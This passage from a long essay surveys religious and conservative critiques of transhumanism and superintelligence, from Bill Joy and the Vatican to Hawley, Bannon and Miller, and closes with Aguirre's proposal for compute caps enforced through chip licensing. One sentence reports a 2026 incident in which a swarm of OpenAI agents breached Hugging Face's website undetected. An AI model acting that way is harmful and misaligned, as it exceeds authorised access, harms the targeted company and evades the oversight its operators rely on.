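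This is a good reply to Joy's complaint that technology had "no brakes", but it also helps his case. A society that refuses to buy a product until its makers abandon it has relinquished that product without unanimous agreement or a police state. This seems to weaken Kurzweil's claim that nobody can stop such technologies.

Brown and Duguid also pointed out that nothing can copy itself without a suitable environment. Artificial replicators would at first survive only in controlled conditions, which people could take away. This is reassuring about nanotechnology but much less so about an engineered virus, which can replicate inside people.

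Their own forecast about AI aged badly. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and learning ability of a five-year-old, and cited experts at a 2000 robotics conference who rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero out of five. Machines now learn and converse fluently. Joy's record is mixed too. He thought the breakthrough to molecular machines that could build almost anything was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not happened.

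### From Joy's essay to the calls for a ban

Joy told Reiss in 2003 that he stood by everything he had written. He had drafted a book of solutions but was holding it back because he was not satisfied with them. By then he wanted scientists to police themselves rather than have governments do it. He expected only a catastrophe would make scientists accept such limits. Markets would not help, he said, because nobody had to pay in advance for the risk of a disaster.

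Joy's later proposals were narrower. Huang (2006) writes in *How much do we need to know?* that by 2006 Joy was urging limits on access to information and technologies that could give malicious individuals unprecedented power. After watching a later talk, Danaylov (2010) summed up Joy's position in *Bill Joy At TED* as "proceed with caution" and called him a cautiously optimistic agnostic.

Much of Joy's argument returned in 2025 and 2026, when Soares, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the signatories of several public declarations called for a halt to superintelligence. Like Joy, they think that some machines are too dangerous to build, that commercial competition will produce them anyway, and that people must act before the first disaster. They also face the same problem of verifying compliance. Joy's fear of knowledge-enabled mass destruction has also returned, as the worry that AI will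 help individuals make biological weapons.

The ban on superintelligence now being proposed is narrower than what Joy wanted. It would leave genetics and nanotechnology alone, along with most present uses of AI, which makes it closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. It would also rely more on governments and the control of computing power than on scientists' consciences. People can support it without sharing Joy's doubts about becoming posthuman, as Soares does.

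## Why do religious critics reject both superintelligence and human enhancement?

Joy doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be human, but he hardly argued for it. The Catholic Church has an argument, and it now applies the same reasoning to AI. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a formal letter of teaching to the whole Church, on how to safeguard the human person in the time of AI. It is 42,000 words long, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026).

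Leo XIV (2026), in the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives" behind the promises of AI. He then turns to human limits and the heart, and presents grace, the help that God gives freely, as an authentic way of becoming "more than human". The chapter ends with "two cities and two loves", Saint Augustine's contrast between a city built on love of self and one built on love of God. Leo therefore objects to transhumanists' expectation that technology will make them more than they are, rather than to their wish to be more.

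### What the Vatican means by transhumanism

In February Leo had authorised a longer study of the subject, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. The study's conclusions carry less authority than an encyclical, but the commission explains its reasons for them.

Paragraph 14 defines transhumanism much as transhumanists do and stresses the wish to overcome ageing and death. Paragraph 15 describes posthumanism "in the strict sense" as denying that there is any human form worth preserving and making the boundary between people and machines fluid. The commission calls transhumanism naive and arrogant, and posthumanism a form of escapism.

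Its "posthumanism" is closer to the critical posthumanism of the humanities than to the view of Bostrom, who wants posthumans to have more of what is good in human life. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an earlier Vatican note on AI, describes a view closer to his. Its ninth footnote says posthumanists expect technology to change us until we are no longer truly human.

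The commission is partly unfair to transhumanists. In paragraph 54 it attributes to both movements the slogan that everything technology can do to improve the human condition must be done. But Bostrom has spent much of his career listing technologies that might kill everyone, and Soares wants governments to ban the one he thinks most powerful. In paragraph 57 the commission traces the wish to reinvent humanity to resentment of life as it is. That may be true of someone who regards her body as a prison, but it is a strange charge against Yudkowsky, whose case for living to 500 starts from the thought that life is good.

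### The argument from the image of God

Taken together, the two documents make an argument with five steps:

1. God made human beings in his image, so their dignity is a gift and does not depend on what they can do. An unconscious patient has as much of it as a professor.
2. A person is a unity of body and soul. The body is part of who she is, and not a container for her mind.
3. A human body has limits, and dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life. People become themselves by accepting the body they have and by giving and receiving love within its limits.
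4. People rightly long to go beyond themselves, but what they long for is union with God, which only God can give.
5. Anyone who tries to engineer this fulfilment will therefore fail, and will also be putting human technique in God's place.

The commission illustrates the fourth step with "transumanar", a word Dante invented for the *Paradiso* that means to pass beyond the human. Dante's traveller does this by being drawn towards God, and he keeps his humanity. Accordingly, paragraph 23 distinguishes a good kind of surpassing, which opens people to something beyond their nature, from a bad kind, which replaces or suppresses the human.

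The first step is that dignity does not depend on ability. If so, nobody needs an enhancement in order to matter, and a society that valued people by their IQ would be making a terrible mistake. But this does not rule out enhancement, because an improvement can be worth having even if it doesn't change a person's worth. The Church has run schools for centuries, though learning Latin adds nothing to a child's dignity.

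Anyone who accepts the second step must reject mind uploading, because if a person is a body and soul together, even a perfectly accurate scan of her brain cannot carry her into a computer. *Antiqua et Nova* explicitly rejects the functionalism most transhumanists rely on, and holds that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions. Joy could have used this argument, but it gives no reason to object to someone living for 500 years in her own body.

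The critics need the third and fourth steps to object to her. The commission criticises the quest for "immanent immortality", an endless life inside this world. But five hundred years is not endless, and Christians themselves hope for an immortal body at the resurrection. Genesis also records Methuselah's 969 years without criticism. The critics can reasonably warn her not to expect from a long life what only God could give her, but she could follow that advice and still take the drug.

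### Which treatments does the Church allow?

The Church's rulings on particular treatments are more permissive than its language about limits suggests. Most of the detail on genetics comes from *Dignitas Personae* (2008), a Vatican instruction on bioethics. Nathaniel Centre's *Dignitas Personae*, a summary by a Catholic bioethics centre in New Zealand, includes the instruction's ruling on ordinary gene therapy.

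| Treatment | Ruling | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy on a patient's body cells | Allowed in principle | It is strictly a treatment, and her descendants will not inherit the change. |
| Gene therapy that descendants would inherit | Forbidden "in its current state" | It could harm them. On embryos it also requires IVF, which the Church rejects. |
| Genetic enhancement | Forbidden | It encourages eugenics, offends against equality and tries to take the Creator's place. |
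| Drugs and implants that raise a healthy adult's abilities | No general ban | The good of the person must remain the goal. |
| Vaccines | Allowed | The objection is to making some of them with cells from aborted foetuses. |

The ban on inherited gene therapy is provisional. The first reason for it would disappear if scientists made the therapy safe. If they corrected the cells that produce a man's sperm, he and his wife could also conceive without IVF. The couple might then spare all their descendants a fatal disease without doing anything the instruction condemns.

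The case against genetic enhancement applies even if the technology is safe. The Vatican argues that enhancement would stigmatise people who lack the qualities their culture happens to admire. It also asks who would decide which changes count as improvements, and concludes that some people would end up imposing their will on others. Joy similarly feared separate and unequal species. A secular reader can accept these arguments, but some would lose their force if enhancement were cheap and available to everybody. The worry about people imposing their will on others would remain, because parents who design a child choose for someone who cannot refuse.

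Adults who enhance themselves are a harder case for the critics. In paragraph 55, the International Theological Commission asks how far people may go in improving their abilities, and answers only that they must balance what is technically possible against what is "humanly sensible". This criterion could permit a pill that helps a tired surgeon concentrate and forbid one that stops her caring about her patients, but it doesn't settle whether she may take one that doubles her memory.

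### Would "givenness" also rule out ordinary medicine?

Secular critics object that people have never treated their natural condition as a gift they must accept. In his essay on posthuman dignity, Bostrom replied that some of nature's gifts are poisoned, and that we are wise to refuse malaria, cancer and dementia. It is also hard to see why a surgeon may remove a tumour if the body's limits deserve respect because they are given.

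The usual reply is that medicine restores the body to its proper form, while enhancement gives it a new one. That distinction fits removing a tumour but fits vaccines poorly. No child is born with lasting immunity to measles, so the vaccine gives a healthy body an ability it never had. Pain in childbirth is also a normal part of human life, and Genesis presents it as a consequence of the Fall, yet Pope Pius XII told doctors in 1956 that they could relieve it.

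Several treatments can also add up to an enhancement. Suppose doctors cure a woman of cancer at 90, heart failure at 100, dementia at 110, and then whatever she gets next. Each cure is clearly therapy. Yet by 150 she has lived longer than any human on record, though nobody set out to enhance her. A critic who wants to stop this has to say which cure she should have refused, which is Yudkowsky's old challenge about the 95-year-old.

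The commission's discussion of disability shows what is worth saving in the idea of givenness. In paragraph 118, the commission suggests that disability can be an occasion for wisdom and beauty and part of who a person is, and contrasts this view with a "culture of waste" that has no use for the weak. If everyone could be upgraded, people might well lose patience with those who stayed as they were. That is a reason to protect people who decline to change, but it doesn't oblige anyone to decline.

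The religious argument is strong against designing children and, if one accepts its account of the person, against uploading. It is rather weak against a 70-year-old taking a drug for ageing.

### Believers who want to become posthuman

Some believers reject the fourth step, or at least its sharp distinction between what God gives and what people make. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, builds on the teaching of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints that human beings can become like God. Its members affirm that God has ordained science and technology among the means to this end, and they expect both to help bring about the immortality and resurrection that prophets foretold. They hold the aspiration claim for religious reasons. The association is independent of the church, which has not adopted its views.

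Religious support for transhumanist goals predates the computer. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all its ancestors from the dead. Russian cosmism, a forerunner of the "C" in TESCREAL, descends largely from him. There is also a Christian Transhumanist Association. The sociologist James Hughes, a former Buddhist monk and a leading transhumanist, has argued that technology could help people cultivate compassion and self-control.

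These believers can draw on the critics' own principles. Catholics regard a doctor's skill as a gift from God, so they do not think that curing a patient with penicillin interferes with God's will. The commission goes further in paragraph 127, describing human beings as stewards who can give new form to the natural order and become agents in the evolution of the universe, though they must respect its laws. Mormon transhumanists would say that their own proposals fit this description.

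The commission answers that union with God is a relationship, not an ability, so no increase in ability could bring it about. That seems right on Christian premises. A man with a perfect memory and a lifespan of a thousand years might love nobody. But this shows only that enhancement is not salvation, and a religious transhumanist can agree while still wanting to live a thousand years. Whether a believer rejects enhancement therefore depends on what she thinks God has left for people to do.

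### Loss of control, idolatry and dehumanisation

Some religious critics of AI fear that people will lose control of it, some that people will worship it, and others that it will make people less human. Only the fear of losing control makes someone an AI-risk thinker. The other two fears could come true even if AI stayed harmless and under human control. For example, a man could pray to a chatbot, or a generation could forget how to comfort a dying friend.

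The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* warns in paragraph 45 that people may become less able to control AI as it learns more independently. Paragraph 101 reports researchers' concern about an "existential risk" to entire regions or to humanity itself, and says this danger "demands serious attention". Extinction is not the document's main reason for concern, however, and the next paragraph treats malicious people as the more immediate problem.

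One religious objection to AI is that it invites idolatry. The idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot speak, whereas AI can speak, or seems to, which may make it more seductive. On this view, because people made the machine and trained it on their own words, anyone who worships it is worshipping humanity and becoming a slave to its work. The Seventh-day Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI* gives as examples the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who founded a church devoted to superintelligence, and the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who said that "we will create God in our own image".

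Making AI safe would not answer the objection about idolatry, and might make it more pressing, because people would be far more tempted to worship a reliable and benevolent superintelligence than a dangerous one. Some supporters of handing control to AI would tell a fully aligned system to arrange the world as it saw fit, which sounds much like a prayer. Enough evidence that this AI was trustworthy could persuade someone who fears only loss of control to welcome it, but would not reassure a critic who fears idolatry.

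The International Theological Commission addresses loss of control more directly, warning in paragraph 38 that AGI could have profound consequences that escape human control, especially where people have let their own abilities decline. It describes a vicious circle in which people ask AI to manage problems that AI has caused, until they cannot turn back. This is close to the scenario that alarmed Joy in Kurzweil's book. The commission also expects AGI to need quantum processors, which today's AI systems do not use, but its warning does not depend on this.

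Paragraph 58 contains a principle from the philosopher Hans Jonas that gives the same reason to reject superintelligence and radical enhancement. Jonas held that people should act only in ways compatible with the permanence of "an authentically human life on earth". An AI that killed everyone would violate this principle, and so would a gentle, voluntary process that left nobody recognisably human after several centuries, although Bostrom could regard that process as a success. Someone who accepts the principle thinks that both would destroy authentically human life, but that only the AI would do so by killing people.

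Leo himself is harder to classify. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* reports that he wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to prevent it from dominating humanity. He explains this as freeing the technology from monopolies and opening it to public debate, and he insists that the Church does not oppose technological progress. Lasting domination by AI would be permanent disempowerment, so he shares at least part of the AI-risk thinkers' fear. But his remedy is aimed at the people who own the machines, and his argument does not depend on a machine that pursues its own goals.

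### Protestant and Orthodox critics

Russell Moore, an American evangelical theologian, welcomed the encyclical in Christianity Today's *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*. He agreed with Leo that AI becoming too human is less of a danger than human beings becoming more like machines. Moore (2025) had expressed a similar fear of dehumanisation a year earlier in *Moore to the Point 9-3-25*, writing that the mystery of life "cannot be uploaded or downloaded or manipulated by technique".

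By September 2026, Moore also feared that humans could lose control of AI. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) discussed the admission by the heads of leading AI companies that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asked why nobody seemed to care. He still disliked the companies and their vision of the future, including uploading, but he thought their leaders could be right about the danger.

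Two other evangelical leaders, the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, had taken this position earlier, in a May 2025 open letter to President Trump. They supported powerful AI tools for curing diseases but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Faith groups have since joined wider declarations against superintelligence.

British Christians are more divided. For Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, published in September 2026, Milla Ling-Davies asked several Christian scientists and ministers about the risk of extinction. John Wyatt, of the AI Christian Partnership, called it overblown, though he expected AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, was suspicious of AI companies that became cautious just as their share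 prices looked shaky. The astrophysicist and minister David Wilkinson and the Baptist minister Mike Jackson both compared AI to the Tower of Babel, a warning about pride that applies whether or not AI could cause extinction.

The materials scientist David Watts told Ling-Davies that the inevitability of superintelligence is a myth based on a materialist worldview. He added that robots need electricity and humans do not, and that rival superintelligences would probably destroy one another. But today's cities depend on electricity for water and food, and the population was far smaller in the millennia when people lived without it. A war between superintelligences might not be much safer for people, either. Watts's religious premise does not help him much, because a machine that can never truly think might still design a plague, just as a virus can kill without thinking.

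The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, is more radical than any of them. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he describes "the Machine" as a single system of technology, money and power that has been uprooting people from nature, place and faith for centuries, and he treats AI and transhumanism as its latest products. He has also suggested that something spiritual and hostile may be coming into the world through AI. He recommends refusal, with each person deciding which technologies to give up. Kingsnorth fears idolatry and dehumanisation above all, but he also counts as an AI-risk thinker because he thinks the Machine is replacing humanity, though his explanation would puzzle most other AI-risk thinkers.

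Outside Christianity, religious leaders have mostly addressed the ordinary ethics of AI. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023, and Buddhists and others followed in 2024. The Call's principles concern matters such as transparency, fairness and privacy, and do not rule out transhumanist goals such as mind uploading.

Some Christian critics say little about losing control of AI because their main concern is salvation. Robert Maginnis of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby group, objects to transhumanism for reasons that would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. He writes that no brain chip can erase sin and that our future does not lie in becoming "something beyond human".

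The Adventist article asks secular readers why human beings should come first at all if they are not made in the image of God. Faggella, who would hand the future to a worthy enough machine, would say that they should not. But people do not usually need a theory of human dignity to object to someone killing their children, and Carlsmith demands that an AI respect the boundaries of those already here without mentioning God. The image of God gives believers a reason to put human beings first even when a machine is cleverer, happier and better behaved. A secular opponent of AI successors has to explain in some other way why those advantages would not justify putting the machine first.

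## Why do conservative politicians and writers attack transhumanism?

American conservatives who attack transhumanism are mostly Christians, and many share the theologians' belief that people should accept their limits. Their politicians also make a more political charge, which a voter who does not believe in the image of God could share. They say that transhumanism is the creed of an elite that despises ordinary people, and that AI and human enhancement would put a few rich people in charge of everyone else. Several speakers made this charge in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, the annual meeting of the nationalist wing of the American right.

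### An elite project

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave the fullest version. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he told the conference, in a passage reprinted in Senator Hawley's office's *ICYMI* (2025). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man.
2. Transhumanists want to overcome what people have in common, such as their limits, weaknesses and ordinary lives. In practice this means replacing common people.
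3. AI takes away ordinary people's work and gives more power to those who already have the most.
4. If this continues, genetically modified "perfect" humans will rule over "imperfect" ones.

The second step is hasty because someone can want to remove human limits without objecting to the people who have them. Many bricklayers have bad backs, but an engineer who wants to abolish back pain does not despise bricklayers or plan to replace them.

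Hawley's evidence for contempt comes largely from Julian Huxley's 1957 essay on transhumanism. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley took this to mean that a few superior people would direct evolution. But Huxley was describing how few people yet understood humanity's place in evolution. Later in the essay he says that the human species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* says that everybody should ideally have the chance to become posthuman, and that it would be worse if only a tiny elite did. So Hawley was wrong to call transhumanism an elite project "by definition", though it could become one in practice.

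His prediction of a caste system, which Joy had also feared, is harder to dismiss. Suppose a treatment costing a million dollars made a child far more intelligent. The children who received it would tend to get the best jobs and could then afford it for their own children. A government could make the treatment free, like schooling, but families who had bought it two generations earlier would already have a large advantage.

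The third step does not depend on transhumanism. Hawley warned that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work. If a devout Baptist who considered transhumanism blasphemous owned a haulage company and bought self-driving trucks, his drivers would still lose their jobs. Hawley came close to admitting this when he said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe".

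Hawley's proposals were also about AI. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) reports that he wanted to reserve most jobs for humans, including all driving, and to let people sue companies that use their data without permission. He also called for government inspections of the most advanced AI systems, protections for children who use chatbots, and freedom for the states to pass their own AI laws. None of these proposals would restrict longevity drugs, so someone who wants to live for 500 years could support them all.

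### Eugenics and the conservative coalition

Rachel Bovard, programme director of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Washington organisation that supports conservative activists, spoke two days before Hawley. In her speech, which The Federalist published as *How To Stop MAGA From Getting Corrupted By Its Own Success* (2025), she calls transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity" and describes genetic enhancement as old-fashioned eugenics backed by venture capital. She predicts that people will use the new technologies to eliminate children with Down syndrome and to end the lives of old people whose care has become a burden.

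The danger to disabled children is real. In Denmark, nearly all women who learn during pregnancy that their child has Down syndrome choose an abortion. But transhumanists did not cause this; it resulted from ordinary hospital screening. Her charge about the old is stranger, since transhumanists want to keep them alive and healthy.

Bovard also worried about who would control the conservative movement. She told her audience that after the Cold War, Wall Street, the neoconservatives and corporate libertarians had taken over the coalition that ordinary conservatives had built. She feared that technology billionaires would now do the same to Donald Trump's coalition. She was grateful for their help in electing him, however, and wanted them to stay in the coalition. Some of the people she had in mind were in the room. The Daily Signal quotes her advising young men of the "Tech Right" who found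 gene-optimised babies intriguing to "throw away your phones and talk to more girls".

She expected AI to be the defining problem-solving technology of the century and wanted America to stay ahead of its adversaries. The AI danger she described was people using it for totalitarian surveillance, so she opposes transhumanism but is not an AI-risk thinker.

### Do these critics expect superintelligence?

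In his 2025 speech, Hawley treated superintelligence mainly as part of the technologists' faith. He feared that a small group would use AI to rule everyone else forever, like the elite in the passage that troubled Joy. He did not discuss AI escaping human control.

But later that month he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for several dangers, including loss of control. He has also kept calling AI a tool. Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026) quotes his Free Press essay, which says AI is "not inherently a blessing or a curse". Hawley seems to think loss of control is possible enough to test for, but he seems to worry more about the people who own the machines.

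Steve Bannon, the strategist behind Trump's 2016 victory, takes technologists' forecasts of superintelligence much more seriously and is appalled by them. According to Salon, he said on his podcast, *War Room*, that AI would bring "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history". He added that the people building it wanted eternal life, money and power, and that "it must be stopped". Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA* quotes his definition of a transhumanist as someone who sees Homo sapiens on one side of the singularity and "Homo sapien-plus" on the other, along with his thesis that AI laboratories are building the Antichrist.

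Joe Allen, who writes and broadcasts for *War Room*, has done the most to turn this into a theory. His book *Dark Aeon* (2023), as quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind" with the machine. Allen thinks the merger has already begun with billions of people using smartphones and will continue with brain implants. He told The Blaze that the motive behind it is "essentially a religious worldview". According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Dark Aeon*, he compares transhumanism to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that hoped to escape the material world through secret knowledge. He also argues that the Covid pandemic sped up the merger because people lived more of their lives online and governments and companies monitored their health. The book then considers the danger of runaway AI.

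Allen mainly argues that powerful people are pursuing a religious programme to join us to machines, and that each stage makes us easier to control. His best point is that people can become dependent on a technology without ever deciding to. But his definition of transhumanism is so broad that it includes a grandmother video-calling her family. It also makes the movement look more deliberate than it is, since companies had an obvious reason to sell video calls during a pandemic.

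He is more cautious than Bannon about superintelligence. He told Salon that the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones takes the singularity "entirely too seriously", while mainstream conservatives either do not know about the technology or do not care. He seems to regard runaway AI as a serious possibility but not a certainty. His fear of control would remain even if machines never became much cleverer than people.

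### An AI-risk advocate among the conservatives

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went to the same conference to recruit allies for AI safety. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller (2025) writes that most people who campaign for AI safety lean left and had ignored the right, even though Republicans controlled the American government. He puts the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity well above 50%.

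Miller had found that many people dismiss extinction as too speculative, so he spent only the first part of his talk on it. In the rest, he described what would happen if the AI companies got everything they wanted. AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area. Nobody would have a job, and the companies would have to fund welfare for every family, which he thought might cost $20 trillion a year. That is about two-thirds of US GDP in 2025. An economy run by superintelligence might be rich enough to pay for this, but Miller asked how long the companies would choose to. He also expected young people to prefer AI partners to human ones, and superintelligence to become a false god.

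Miller also adapted the conservative case for borders. He compared superintelligences to immigrants who would take everyone's jobs, never assimilate, and multiply from a few into billions. He argued that an American-made superintelligence would not be American "in any meaningful sense", so the country would gain nothing by building one before China did. Once both governments saw that the race would end in disaster for both, he argued, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban. But a government that thought it could control its own superintelligence would still have a strong reason to build one in secret.

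Miller said that most AI developers in America were liberal atheists from the Bay Area who viewed traditional religion with contempt and hoped AI would fill a "god-shaped hole in their souls". During another session, he told an executive of Palantir, a company that sells data analysis and AI to governments, that people in the AI industry were mostly "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who saw humanity as a bootloader. Musk's posts are evidence that he sees humanity this way, but Miller offered no evidence in his talk about what most developers believe.

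He also counted rationalists among the people who want an AI god, although Yudkowsky, their founder, has spent years trying to stop anyone from building one. Kaj Sotala, the former transhumanist, objected in the comments that much of the talk demonised people in AI safety, and he expected it to lead sympathetic listeners to discount those who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that campaigners had to make building superintelligence morally shameful. He dismissed much technical safety work as a way for companies to look responsible while they kept developing AI.

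The following week, Miller called the talk "pretty successful" and reported many good questions, a lot of interest from conservative media and a short interview with Allen, who had also interviewed Soares. His own account does not show that he changed anyone's mind.

Miller criticizes transhumanists, but he has not always opposed genetic enhancement. His 2013 essay for the website Edge, "Chinese Eugenics", predicted that China would let parents select embryos for intelligence and could leave the West behind within a couple of generations. He worried that Western countries would respond with a bioethical panic, and urged them to ask what they could learn from the Chinese. Bovard would call this kind of embryo selection eugenics. Unless he has changed his mind, Miller is an AI-risk thinker who rejects the replacement claim but accepts some enhancement, and his disagreement with "transhumanists"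 is mainly about machines.

### The replies from the right

*The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia*, published in The American Conservative soon after the conference, accuses Hawley of treating a fringe idea as a major enemy. It argues that conservatives have lacked a defining opponent since the fall of communism, and that the threat of "tech-bro eugenicists" helps Hawley win support for regulation and an alliance with trade unions. The article describes the longevity routines of people like Bryan Johnson as bizarre but mostly harmless. It adds that Trump's supporters voted against mass immigration and "wokeness", and that robots could pick fruit and build houses instead of migrant workers.

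The article is probably right that few Republican voters think about transhumanism. But an idea held by very few people can matter a great deal if those people run the leading AI companies. Voters also worry about AI itself. In a Pew survey cited by Salon, 56% of Republicans feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating it. Even The American Conservative accepts "some basic regulations" to stop a machine from taking over the world.

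Other critics on the right object to the pessimism. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid economic growth, called Hawley's speech "thoroughly Down Wing", its term for resistance to technological progress.

Technology investors allied with the right share this optimism, though they disagree about the danger. Hawley scornfully quoted the claim that AI "will save the world", from the title of a 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen. Andreessen argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no more wish to kill us than a toaster has. He also expects it to raise wages by making workers more productive. But software can do harm without any such wish. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked together to breach the website of another AI company, Hugging Face, and went undetected.

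Peter Thiel, who has put millions of dollars into anti-ageing research, takes the danger of superintelligence more seriously than Andreessen does. According to Truthdig, he thinks fears about AI may be well founded, but that a world government set up to prevent disaster would be the Antichrist. He wants to find a way to avoid both. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he hesitated before agreeing that the human race should endure. Thiel, who calls himself a Christian, also complained that transhumanism is too modest because it would change people's bodies but not their souls.

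Truthdig argues that transhumanists and religious conservatives are beginning to merge, citing Thiel's beliefs and Musk's recent description of himself as a "cultural Christian". There is little evidence of this among religious conservatives. Bannon includes superintelligence in his account of the end times, but as the enemy of Christ.

### The Republican split in 2026

The disagreement over AI has since reached the top of the party. In June 2026 Senator Hawley told a conservative gala that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He asked Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and the party of the worker and the family, according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (Hawley, 2026), he argued that Americans had never simply let markets decide,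 citing Abraham Lincoln's offer of 160 acres to each settler during the Civil War.

Vice President JD Vance, whom Thiel mentored, has expressed a vaguer unease. *Vance Sees 'Really Weird, Dark Spiritual Energy' Around AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he has noticed a spiritual darkness surrounding the AI industry. His remark is about the people who build AI and does not indicate whether he expects them to build superintelligence.

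On 15 September Bannon spoke at a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington, directly after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders had warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape human control, and Bannon praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Bannon accused AI companies of wanting the public to bear the risks while they kept the profits. Sanders wanted Congress to act, but Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred an order from Trump, who had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" the day before. Bannon has also joined public statements against superintelligence.

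Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was open to some guardrails but ruled out a moratorium because he thought America would lose the race. That week opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Lower (2026) reported in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* that Republican leaders were calling the alarm about AI a political hoax. Hawley did not follow them. By early October his campaign against the AI companies had exposed a rift with Trump, according to a Politico report summarised in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

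## What does keeping the future human ask for, and can posthumanists agree to it?

Bannon has joined trade unions, churches and AI researchers in supporting the Future of Life Institute's campaign for a human future. The demands in its main texts are narrower than the opposition to becoming posthuman that its name suggests. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the institute, set out his own version of the case in a long essay in March 2025.

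### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality (the range of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). A self-driving car has autonomy, GPT-4 had generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has great intelligence at a single task. Each still needs people to supply what it lacks. AlphaFold, for example, cannot choose which disease to study or run the laboratory that studies it.

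Aguirre thinks only humans now combine all three properties at a high level. A machine that also combined them could replace workers, while a lesser machine would only help them. He calls such a machine "full AGI" if it can do nearly every mental task at least as well as the top experts. He believes companies want it because it could replace people, since wages make up a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year.

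Like I. J. Good, Aguirre expects such a machine to lead to superintelligence, and he doubts that competing companies would hold it back. He asks us to imagine a chief executive whose staff work a hundred times faster than she does, so that they do two and a half weeks' work in the hour she spends reading a report. The gap in understanding would be far wider with a superintelligence, and he compares a human in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors.

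The comparison is a good argument against relying on supervision but a weaker one against trust, because nobody designed General Motors to care about ferns, whereas a company might manage to design an AI that cares about people. Aguirre answers that nobody knows how to do this. He also thinks obedience would not be enough, because an obedient AGI could still put most people out of work, give its owners more power than governments have, and provoke a war with countries that feared it.

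### Limits on computing power

Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation that goes into AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. His proposal has two caps:

- No more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total may go into producing an AI system's output, including all its training. This is about 50 times the estimated training computation of GPT-4, and was more than anyone had used when he wrote.
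- No AI system may run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model, needed roughly this speed to solve abstract puzzles as quickly as a person.

The total includes the computation used to train any other model that the system learned from. Without that rule, a company could train an enormous model, use it to teach a small one, and report only the computation for the small one.

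Enforcement would depend on the chips. Only one company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one other manufactures most of the chips, so governments would have few firms to inspect. Each chip could require a licence that its supervisor renews periodically, and an AI would stop running if the supervisor withheld the renewal. The supervisor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away.

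Aguirre suggests that the United States begin with a pause on larger training runs and then negotiate a treaty with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would adjust the caps. Since a dangerous AGI might use less computation than the caps allow, he would also make the developers of any system with all three properties liable for the harm it did, even if they had been careful. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply to be exempt from this stricter liability.

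The caps on computation may not limit AI's capabilities for long. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems became more efficient at the same rate, the training cap would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years to keep AI from becoming more capable. He accepts that governments might have to lower the cap, and that computation could eventually become a poor measure of danger.

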